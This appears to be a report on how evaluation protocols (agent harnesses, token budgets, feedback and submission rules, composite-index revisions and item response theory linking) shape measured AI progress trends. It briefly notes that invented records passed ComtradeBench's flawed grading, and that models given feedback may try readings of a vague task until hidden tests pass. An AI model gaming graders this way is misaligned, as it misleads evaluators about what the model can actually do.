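On the harder questions, the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst of three harnesses was 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5. Three scores will differ by chance even if the harnesses are equally good, so GPT-5.5's 6-point gap may be mostly due to chance.

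Opus 4.7's figure is also uncertain because a software fault cut short about a fifth of its attempts in the two planning harnesses. The 14-point gap counts those attempts as failures, and excluding them doubles the gap to 28 points. The larger figure could be too high if the fault mostly affected long attempts, which tend to be on harder questions. On the easier questions, where Opus 4.7 did best in the simple loop, excluding the faulty attempts shrank its gap from 13 points to 3. The rule for counting crashed attempts is part of the protocol, and here it mattered about as much as the harness.

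If the 28-point figure is right, switching between Opus 4.7's best and worst harnesses changes its score relative to GPT-5.5's by at least 22 points, because GPT-5.5's score changes by no more than 6.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Results on the easier questions partly supported this, as Haiku had the largest gap, at 23 points. But on the harder questions, Opus 4.7 gained more from the planning harnesses than the two smaller Claude models did, at least when faulty attempts were excluded. So we can't assume that harness effects will fade as models improve.

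Differences in tools may explain part of the gains, so the experiment doesn't show that planning caused them. The simple loop had a web browser, whereas the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A harness that makes the model write a plan may replace some of what that mode normally provides, so the gaps might be smaller with reasoning on.

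### When the harness changes the ranking

If every model gained ten points from a new harness, the ranking would stay the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far real harnesses depart from this uniform effect. Its main data were 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many models in more than one harness.

They split the variation in results by source. Some of it reflects differences between models that persist in any harness. Some reflects fit, meaning that a particular model suits a particular harness unusually well or badly. With a very large number of tasks, their measure of agreement between two harnesses reduces to

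agreement = V(model) / (V(model) + V(fit))

where V stands for variance. A value of 1 means that both harnesses rank the models identically, apart from chance, and a value near 0 means that one ranking tells you almost nothing about the other.

Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. These estimates are rough because most benchmarks had only two harnesses. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, or from almost no agreement to a fair amount.

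Adding tasks does little to fix this, because each new task goes through the same harness and repeats the same advantage. On Online-Mind2Web, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Averaging over n harnesses helps more, because it divides V(fit) by n. If V(fit) equals V(model), reliability can reach at most 0.50 with one harness, 0.67 with two and 0.80 with four. At Online-Mind2Web's estimated level of agreement, V(fit) is five to six times V(model), and raising the limit to 0.75 would take about 17 harnesses.

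The same leaderboard ranks combinations of model and harness with reliability values between 0.94 and 0.99. Companies choosing a finished product can therefore trust the ranking, but it is often unreliable for judging which company trained the better model.

Even if two harnesses agree perfectly on how models compare, switching between them can distort a trend. If evaluators switch partway through to a harness that adds ten points to every model's score, the measured gain over the period includes those ten points.

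Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also analyzed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They found that a specialized harness made all models more accurate and cheaper to run on ScienceAgentBench, while switching harnesses on GAIA helped some models and hurt others. In the strongest cases, a different harness reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. By their estimate, the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so that saving equals roughly two years of ordinary price declines.

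Gundlach and colleagues also found that the harness explains more of the variation in scores than the model does, after allowing for cost and benchmark. Hardy and colleagues found that neither clearly explains more than the other. Their more cautious result seems safer, because most harnesses on the leaderboard appear on only one benchmark, which makes the harness's effect difficult to separate from the benchmark's. Neither analysis shows how much of the rise in scores over the years came from better harnesses, and Gundlach and colleagues say their data don't cover enough time to show this.

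### When the harness does the work

A harness can also take over so much of a task that the model hardly matters. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports this for ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original harness itself retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no AI model scored 96.8.

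The grading was also flawed because it checked the form of the submission and the agent's report about it but never compared the records with the true ones. Invented records therefore scored as well as correct ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models with each combination of old and new harness and old and new grading. In the old harness, the models submitted identical data, so they all got the same score even with the new grading. The new harness returned the work to the models, but the old grading missed many of their failures. With both the new harness and the new grading, scores for an expanded set of eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

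Re-running the models with only one repair at a time would have suggested that neither repair did much. This is an extreme case of changes interacting, which makes it hard to work out how much each one contributes to a protocol effect. It also shows how a benchmark can appear saturated when the models are far from mastering the task.

### A shared harness or each model's own

One way to remove harness differences is to run every model in the same harness. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, describes a full run of the then-current models in SWE-bench's small command-line harness, and welcomes having results that the AI companies didn't produce themselves.

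A shared harness can still favor some models. Scale AI, which builds coding benchmarks, compared models in a generic harness with the same models in their developers' own products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Its *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that models in their developers' products did 1.5 to 2 times as much exploring, searching and running of code, and scored noticeably higher. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also reports that GPT-5.4 models did better in Codex CLI than in a harness with only a command line.

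One possible cause, Gundlach and colleagues suggest, is that a company can train its model inside its own harness and adjust the two to each other. They have no direct evidence that Anthropic benefits from this, though Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench. If the practice spreads, a neutral harness will become less and less like the software new models are trained in. Scores measured in the neutral harness would then rise more slowly than the performance people get from the products.

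Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using the leading products to find out what AI can do at its best. The two approaches could reasonably produce different trends. If a chart switches from one to the other partway through, the switch can distort the trend.

When Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified set-up on February 12, 2026, it changed the harness, code execution environments and token limits all at once, then re-ran its key models. Epoch AI reported in its changelog that performance improved "significantly" but gave no before-and-after scores, so it remains unclear how much the new set-up raised them.

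Epoch AI otherwise handled the break sensibly. It gave the new set-up a new version number, and its default chart leaves out all earlier results. This shortens the charted history, since any model that Epoch AI didn't re-run disappears. The new limit of 2 million tokens, not counting text stored from earlier steps, is high enough that models rarely reach it unless they get stuck in a loop, so the budget should no longer hold scores down much on this benchmark.

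### What a larger token budget buys

Other benchmarks have much tighter limits. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AI Security Institute study by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), tested three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without it.

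All runs used the same simple harness, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. When a conversation grew too long for the model to read, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but a run ended early if it kept repeating the same one.

Three of the five main benchmarks appear here for the first time. TerminalBench has a model carry out tasks through a computer's command line. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, and HealthBench scores replies in medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. The table shows the gain from the usual budget to the large one, averaged over both conditions. The last column divides that gain by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets, which gives the points gained per tenfold increase in budget.

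| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Large budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
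| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain was small, but its budget rose by only about a third. Scaled to a tenfold budget increase, the gain is closer to FrontierMath's than to SWE-Bench Pro's. This figure is uncertain because it extrapolates far from a small change, and the usual budget is itself estimated from a time limit. But all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit, so a much larger budget would probably raise scores further. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference.

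The FrontierMath result is the least certain. With only 12 tasks, solving one more task in every run adds 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half tasks. McFadyen and colleagues report that gain as 11.7 ± 11.0 points, and the gain on Humanity's Last Exam as 11.9 ± 10.4.

They also reused results from two cybersecurity tests. In one, a set of 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. In the other, a simulated attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest and newest models had leveled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have gone as far as it could, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps and so probably had little room left to improve.

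### Second attempts and feedback

In these experiments, a larger budget let the model give more answers as well as reason for longer. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model couldn't identify the correct one.

The rule on how many answers a model may submit can greatly change its score, even when its knowledge stays the same. Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to four answers, with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% chances of being right. If it submits only its best guess, it succeeds 40% of the time. If it submits its top two and gets credit for either, it succeeds 70% of the time. If it is told when an answer is wrong and can try again, it always succeeds within four tries.

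McFadyen and colleagues measured how much scores rose between the first answer and the end of the run. They converted HealthBench to a pass-or-fail score.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain when told right or wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

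The effect of feedback was statistically significant only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, models' scores kept rising for 12 or 13 submissions, mostly through short attempts at an answer, which looks a lot like working through a list of candidates. On SWE-Bench Pro, feedback shows whether a patch passes the hidden tests. Since many of these tests require details missing from the instructions, some of the gain may come from models trying different readings of a vague request until a patch passes.

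The table also shows why SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench gained almost nothing from larger budgets. Extra submissions helped a good deal on both, but most of the gain came in the first three or four tries, which seem to have fit within the usual budget. A test that allowed only one submission would have missed that gain at any budget.

Without feedback, some of the gain comes from the generous scoring rule. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only one answer per run, either the first or the last, scores fell on most benchmarks. HealthBench scores fell the most, because models often replaced a good reply with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct patch once they had it.

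How much of this carries over to ordinary use depends on whether anyone can check the answer. A programmer can run a test and tell the model it failed, and a computer can check a formal proof. Someone who asks a difficult medical question usually can't tell whether the reply is right, and won't give the model credit for a good reply it later took back. For that person, the score for a single answer is more realistic.

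Software projects give more detailed feedback than "right" or "wrong", but tests that allow the model only one attempt leave it out. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human patches that the projects had previously accepted. Some patches had bugs, and others worked but fell short of the project's coding standards.

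A human developer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again, but the models got only one attempt. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. A one-attempt test can understate how useful a model is to someone willing to work with it, even though its automatic grading overstates how often the first attempt is good enough.

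The choice of grader may affect the trend too. The models improved by 9.6 fewer points a year when graded by the maintainers' decisions than when graded by the automatic tests. This is weak evidence, because the standard error is 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### How a fixed budget can hide progress

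Using the same token budget every year prevents budget increases from inflating the trend, but it can also hide real improvement. The scores below are invented for two models whose results improve at different rates as the budget grows.

| Token budget | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| 1 million | 30% | 42% | 12 points |
| 10 million | 34% | 60% | 26 points |

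An evaluator who always allows 100,000 tokens will find an improvement of 4 points, while one who always allows 10 million will find 26, even though both keep their protocol fixed and measure correctly.

If budgets grow along with the models, the old model's published score might come from 100,000 tokens and the new model's from 10 million. Say the chart shows a rise of 40 points. Giving the old model the larger budget adds 14 points to its score, which leaves a gap of 26 points between the models at that budget. The growing budget therefore inflates the trend by just over half. Testing both models at the small fixed budget would show only 4 of those 26 points.

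Real models show something like this pattern, though less neatly. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. The newer models solved tasks that older ones couldn't, and on most benchmarks they were also more consistent on the tasks they could solve. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the short hacking challenges, both improvements were concentrated in the harder tasks, which a small budget is most likely to cut off.

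A small budget can also exaggerate progress. If the old model needs 150,000 tokens for a task and the new one needs 90,000, a limit of 100,000 makes it look as if only the new model can do it. This is realistic, because on four of the six benchmarks examined, newer models used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, where larger budgets helped most, there was no clear reduction in token use.

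McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten separate runs that shared the same total token budget, counting a success if any of the ten succeeded. On average over the six models, ten runs raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. The newer models tended to gain less from the split on all five main benchmarks, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

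With only six models, this pattern is loose but plausible. An older model that succeeds occasionally benefits from more attempts, whereas a newer one that usually succeeds has little left to gain. Going from one attempt to ten would therefore tend to narrow the gap between old and new models, while going from a small token budget to a large one would tend to widen it. A more generous protocol can thus shift the trend in either direction.

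### Matched budgets or whole curves

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets within a wide shared range, and reporting each model's score as a curve over that range. Evaluators could take the simpler option of matching budgets without reporting curves. Each model would then have one score, which fits on an ordinary trend chart, and evaluators could measure the protocol effect directly by re-running an old model at a new budget.

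The result of a comparison at a single matched budget depends on which budget is chosen. In the invented example, the improvement could be 4, 12 or 26 points. The right choice depends on what the reader wants to know. A business with thousands of routine requests may care about the smallest budget, and a government worried about well-funded attackers should care about the largest. The unit matters too, since equal numbers of tokens can have very different prices. Matching by cost or time would give different trends.

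A curve avoids the choice and shows whether a score was still rising when the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues summarize this with the slope at the limit:

slope = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the number of points a score gains per tenfold increase in token budget. If the last doubling added 3 points, the slope is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10. A slope below 1 is treated as leveling off. If the slope is still steep at the budget limit, the score is best read as a minimum, and two such scores are weak evidence of how the models would compare with a larger budget.

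One long run can provide the data for a curve of scores against token budgets, because it supplies a result for every smaller budget. If a model first reaches the correct answer after 700,000 tokens, it counts as a failure at 500,000 and a success at 1 million. But a model might pace itself differently if it were told that its budget was small. Epoch AI's harness, for example, reports the number of tokens left to the model after each turn. Cutting a long run short in such a harness would probably understate what the model could do with a small budget from the start.

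Even a full curve describes only one harness, one submission rule and one kind of feedback. Hardy and colleagues' results suggest that adding a second harness would often reveal more about the models than adding tasks. An evaluator with limited money might do better to test fewer tasks in two harnesses, with a generous token budget in each.

For measuring trends, the strongest argument for long runs is that companies withdraw old models. Evaluators who save the full record of a 10-million-token run can later estimate the model's score at 1 million tokens, but if they stop at 1 million, they can't find out how it would have done with 10 million once the model is withdrawn.

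## Composite indices: joining scores across versions

The best models approach the maximum score on a single benchmark within a few years, so several organizations combine many benchmarks into one number. The firm Artificial Analysis, for example, publishes a widely followed Intelligence Index, a weighted average of about ten tests that it runs itself. The highest score on the index fell from 73 in December 2025 to 50 in January 2026, rose to 61 in early June and 63 in August, then fell to 53 in September. Both drops came after the firm changed the index, so they don't show that the best models got worse.

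### Nine versions in eleven months

For version 4.0, released in January 2026, Artificial Analysis removed three tests that the top models had nearly mastered, covering general knowledge, competition mathematics and programming puzzles. It replaced them with GDPval-AA, in which models produce professional documents such as slides and spreadsheets; AA-Omniscience, which measures factual recall and how often a model guesses wrongly; and CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. According to VentureBeat, GPT-5.2 led on CritPt with 11.5%. In an equally weighted average of ten tests, replacing a score of 90% with one of 11.5% lowers the average by almost 8 points, so three such swaps would explain the whole drop from 73 to 50.

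The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions from January to November 2026. The table leaves out two small September updates, which changed the AI judges and how the firm calculates ratings.

| Version | Month in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Three new tests in place of three old ones, new weights |
| 4.1 | June | Harder successors to two tests, one test dropped, higher turn limits, more weight on agent tasks |
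| 4.1.1 | August | New AI graders for three tests, a corrected version of a fourth |
| 4.2 | September | Two new tests of office work, one science test dropped, fixes to answer keys and time limits |
| 4.3 | September | New TerminalBench tasks in a different harness, a new agent test in place of an old one |
| 5.0 | October | Three tests added and four dropped, only the hardest physics problems kept, new weights |
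| 5.0.1 | November | Physics answers regraded |

Since version 4.0, the index has dropped six of its ten original tests and revised the other four. Most of the new tests are harder, but some changes raised scores. For example, version 4.2 raised the time limit for programs in one coding test from 60 seconds to 300, because correct but slow code had been failing.

Artificial Analysis (2026) compared the same models' scores before and after version 4.1.1, which mainly changed the grading. Most models moved by less than a point, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. These protocol effects are small compared with the earlier cases, but the models near the top are close together, with only one point separating Claude Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

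The announcements of versions 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 give new scores without the old ones, but they show that the gap between two unchanged models can shift within a month. Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol under version 4.2. Under version 4.3, also released in September, Astra scored 53 and Sol 47, a gap of 6 points.

### Joining versions with a conversion factor

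The simplest way to continue an old series is to find a model with a score under both versions and use the ratio as a conversion factor, much as one would convert dollars to euros. Under version 3.0, AIgazine listed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at 73 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 70. The scores reported for version 4.0 were 50, 48 and 49, which give three different factors:

- GPT-5.2: 50 / 73 = 0.68
- Claude Opus 4.5: 49 / 70 = 0.70
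- Gemini 3 Pro: 48 / 73 = 0.66

No single factor can be right for all three models, because multiplying their scores by a positive number never changes their order, and the order changed. Opus 4.5 moved from three points behind Gemini 3 Pro to ahead of it. The published figures also vary slightly. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* shows GPT-5.2 at 51, which would make its factor 0.70.

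Small differences between the three factors change the estimated gain by several points. By early June, Claude Opus 4.8 led version 4.0 with 61.4 points. Dividing that score by each factor gives 90, 88 or 93 on the old scale, where the record had been 73. The gain since December is therefore 17, 15 or 20 points, depending on which model's factor is used.

The June change to version 4.1 allows a better test because more models have scores under both the old and new versions. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) copied the old scores on June 7, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published the new ones nine days later.

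| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | 0.80 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | 0.80 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | 0.78 |

GPT-5.5 lost about 5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 11, so subtracting a fixed number would work no better than multiplying by a fixed factor. The new version gave more weight to agent tasks, which probably lowered scores most for models that are weaker at them. A single conversion factor can't account for this interaction between model and protocol, which the first section describes.

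The errors compound when someone converts a score across several versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August. Converting that back to version 4.0 with GPT-5.5's factor, and then to version 3.0 with Opus 4.5's, gives 98.5. Using the factors from MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Gemini 3 Pro instead gives 123, which exceeds the index's maximum of 100 because multiplying by a ratio doesn't cap the result.

Re-running every old model on each new version would make conversion unnecessary, but companies withdraw models, and the hardest tests reveal little about weak ones. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both score zero, the test can't show which is better.

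### Linking benchmarks through shared models

Item response theory, the method that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's individual tasks, can also treat a whole benchmark as a single item. Psychologists developed it for education, where students often need comparable results from exams of different difficulty. Each model gets one number for its ability. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases:

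expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. METR uses the same S-shaped curve but bases a task's difficulty on how long people need to complete it, while here a computer estimates all the numbers from the scores.

Suppose three models have taken two benchmarks, but only model B has taken both. The percentages in brackets are predictions.

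| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average of actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | (6%) | 50% |
| Model B | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model C | (94%) | 50% | 50% |

Averaging the actual scores makes the models look equal, but their odds of success differ. On the easy benchmark, A's odds are even and B's are 4 to 1, four times as high. On the hard benchmark, B's odds are 1 to 4 and C's are even, again four times as high. If both benchmarks have the same slope, C's odds should be 16 times A's on either one, although A and C never took the same test. C should therefore score about 94% on the easy benchmark, and A about 6% on the hard one.

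With a slope of 0.1, multiplying the odds by four takes ln(4) / 0.1, or about 14 points of ability. That puts B 14 points above A and C 28 points above A. The odds determine only the gaps, so someone has to choose where the scale starts.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this on a much larger scale, with 41 benchmarks. It builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which linked about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures every other model relative to those two. Epoch AI estimates abilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a range of plausible values for each.

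The slopes differ a lot. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of ability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A 10-percentage-point rise in score therefore reflects a much larger improvement on WeirdML, but both rises would count equally in a plain average of the two scores.

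Artificial Analysis has adopted the same approach for its historical charts. *AI Trends* describes the firm's Progress Index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across its tests, and uses it to show progress over time, with separate trends for countries and for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The firm keeps its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of today's hardest tests, for ranking current models. This division is sensible because a weighted average is easy to understand, and a ranking of current models doesn't need scores that are comparable with last year's.

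### What the linked scores show

Scores on the ECI have risen steadily, with no drops like those in the Intelligence Index. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting models without reasoning training and to the reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The line for models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rose by 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rose by 14 points a year.

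An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward. It included older models, going back to late 2021, and looked for the date at which a single change in slope best fit the data. In both analyses, progress roughly doubled in speed, but the dates of the change are five months apart.

Individual scores are less precise than the trend makes them appear. Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the recent rate. Epoch AI also recalculates every score when new data arrives, so older models' scores can change. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 2.0 points in the earlier analysis but trailed it by 0.3 points by September.

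A blogger known as datamager took the opposite approach and froze each model's score once it was published. The blogger used item response theory to join four versions of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, taken from archived copies of the firm's leaderboards. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, the top score on the firm's index fell from 69 to 61, while datamager's index rose from 1,571 to 1,900.

The table compares three of the models that have scores on both datamager's index and Epoch AI's. The last two columns show how quickly scores improved between the models.

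| Index | o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | o1 to GPT-5, per year | GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 142.7 | 150.0 | 161.1 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| datamager's index | 1,200 | 1,571 | 1,900 | 581 | 357 |

Progress continued at about the same speed after GPT-5 on the ECI but slowed by almost 40% on datamager's index. Different units can't explain this, because changing units would scale the speeds before and after GPT-5 by the same proportion. The indices use different benchmarks and fitting methods, and one stretches part of the scale relative to the other. Three models are weak evidence for a trend, and the ECI would also show some slowing if GPT-5.6 Sol's score were at the low end of its interval. Still, the comparison suggests that item response theory is more reliable for determining whether scores rose than whether the rise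 sped up.

### Where the links can break

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. But models are better at some tasks than others, as the unequal losses in June show, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model can get a low score despite being excellent in its field. If new benchmarks mostly test coding, a model that is good at coding will seem to have gained general ability.

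In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower version of this assumption by checking whether newer models have improved more on hard tasks than a general rise in ability would predict. In METR's data, newer models' gains appear to shift toward longer tasks. But a statistical model with a single rising ability reproduces most of that pattern, because strong models have no room left to improve on short tasks.

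They then checked whether a single ability score missed anything in LiveCodeBench, whose programming problems models solve without a harness. For each of 66 models, they estimated ability from the easy and medium problems alone and used that estimate to predict success on the hard ones. Models released after September 2024 did better than predicted, by enough to raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%. A single score therefore works fairly well for competitive programming but misses a real gain on the hardest problems.

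Linked benchmarks also need enough models in common. In the example, the comparison of A with C depends entirely on B. That is too little data to estimate the slopes, and if the hard benchmark's slope were 0.2 instead of 0.1, C would be 7 points above B instead of 14. To avoid the worst cases, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes carry little information. Some links are still weak. For example, the interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max spans 17 points, enough to cover anything from an ordinary 2025 model to one of the best of early 2026.

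Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, scores from the internal and public versions are not comparable because the two share too few results, even though both use the same method.

For trends, the most important assumption is that a benchmark's difficulty stays fixed. Contamination breaks it by making an old benchmark easier for newer models. Suppose model B scored 80% on the easy benchmark but would have scored 60% if it hadn't memorized some answers. Without the memorized answers, its odds would be 1.5 times A's instead of four times, and the gap between them would shrink from 14 points to 4. C would also drop by 10 points relative to A, although nothing was wrong with C's own score, because an error in a linking model's score passes to every model linked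 to A through it.

With dozens of benchmarks, one contaminated link matters much less, because the others pull the estimate back. But they can't correct an error they all share. If developers tune their models for public benchmarks in general, the whole frontier will look too capable. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail the best closed ones.

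A better harness, like contamination, makes the same tasks easier. Analysts using item response theory can handle an announced change, such as the new TerminalBench harness in version 4.3, by treating the old and new tests as separate benchmarks and linking them through models tested on both. Gradual harness improvements are harder to correct for. Meng and colleagues point out that new models almost always run in new harnesses, so analysts can't use agent benchmark data to separate the effects of the two.

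This kind of drift bends the trend only if it speeds up. If better harnesses added two points every year, the line would be steeper but still straight. The drift may well have sped up, since reasoning models, larger token budgets and agent harnesses all arrived at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found acceleration in the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Most mathematics tests need little or no harness, so better harnesses probably don't explain the whole bend.

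The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so larger budgets and better harnesses can help less than on the other three measures. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have trained models for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The result is too weak to overturn the other three, but it is consistent with part of the acceleration having come from larger budgets and better harnesses.

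### Does a bend in the curve mean acceleration?

Even with perfect data, using these charts to measure the speed of progress is open to objection, because a point on the ECI is not a quantity of anything, unlike a month of survival or a dollar of revenue. The scores put models in order, but many different scales would give the same order, and a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another.

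A small change to the formula shows how serious this is. Take benchmarks with a slope of 0.1 and define a model's "strength" as e^(0.1 × ability) and a benchmark's "resistance" as e^(0.1 × difficulty). The formula becomes

expected score = strength / (strength + resistance)

A steady gain of 14 points a year is now a fourfold increase in strength every year, so the straight line has become an exponential curve. Every prediction is the same as before, so no benchmark result could show which chart is right.

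The bend in the ECI is especially open to this objection because the slow and fast periods barely overlap on the scale. The record-setting models without reasoning training ended at 137.6, and the reasoning models started at 136.6. Counting each point above 137 as less than half a point would remove most of the difference in speed. The data couldn't rule out that rescaling, because no two groups of record-setting models covered the same stretch of the scale at different speeds.

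Epoch AI accepts that the size of a point is arbitrary but argues that relative changes in slope are still meaningful. A gain of 10 points multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor whether a model starts at 100 or at 140. That gives the unit a clear definition, and on that definition progress did speed up. But equal changes in the odds may not be equally useful, equally hard to achieve or equally important for the economy. Artificial Analysis uses an ordinary average, but it also has to choose a scale for one of the tests it includes. Judges compare models' work in pairs, which produces chess-style ratings, and the firm converts 2,000 rating points into the full range from 0 to 100%. If it used 1,000 points instead, a given lead would count twice as much.

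Another reply is to check the index against a measure with natural units, such as METR's time horizon. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found that the horizon's growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, while the ECI's growth sped up by 90% in April of that year. This is useful support but not conclusive, because METR's chart also depends on a choice of scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal steps along its logarithmic axis are not equally difficult.

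The ratio between the two measures isn't fixed either. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling time of 130 days for reasoning models. METR's figure for models since 2024 is 89 days, which would correspond to about 20 points a year at the same ratio.

Some questions about speed don't depend on an index's units. On datamager's index, the best open-weight model reached GPT-5's score in January 2026, about five months after GPT-5 came out. Stretching the scale would move both models' scores together and leave the delay unchanged. It also wouldn't change which of two models released at the same time scored higher. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI and the best new model without reasoning training scored 135.2, with no overlap between their intervals. Reasoning models were clearly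 ahead by then, but how much faster they have improved since depends on the scale.

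## When the clock starts: time to saturation and early testing

Measuring progress in months avoids the trouble with index points, because a month is the same length in every year. One popular measure is the time from a benchmark's launch to the first human-level or near-perfect score. These times seem to be shrinking, which many people take as a sign that AI is improving faster. But the result depends on when someone starts and stops counting, and benchmarks leave a lot of room for choice in both.

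### The chart of shrinking lifespans

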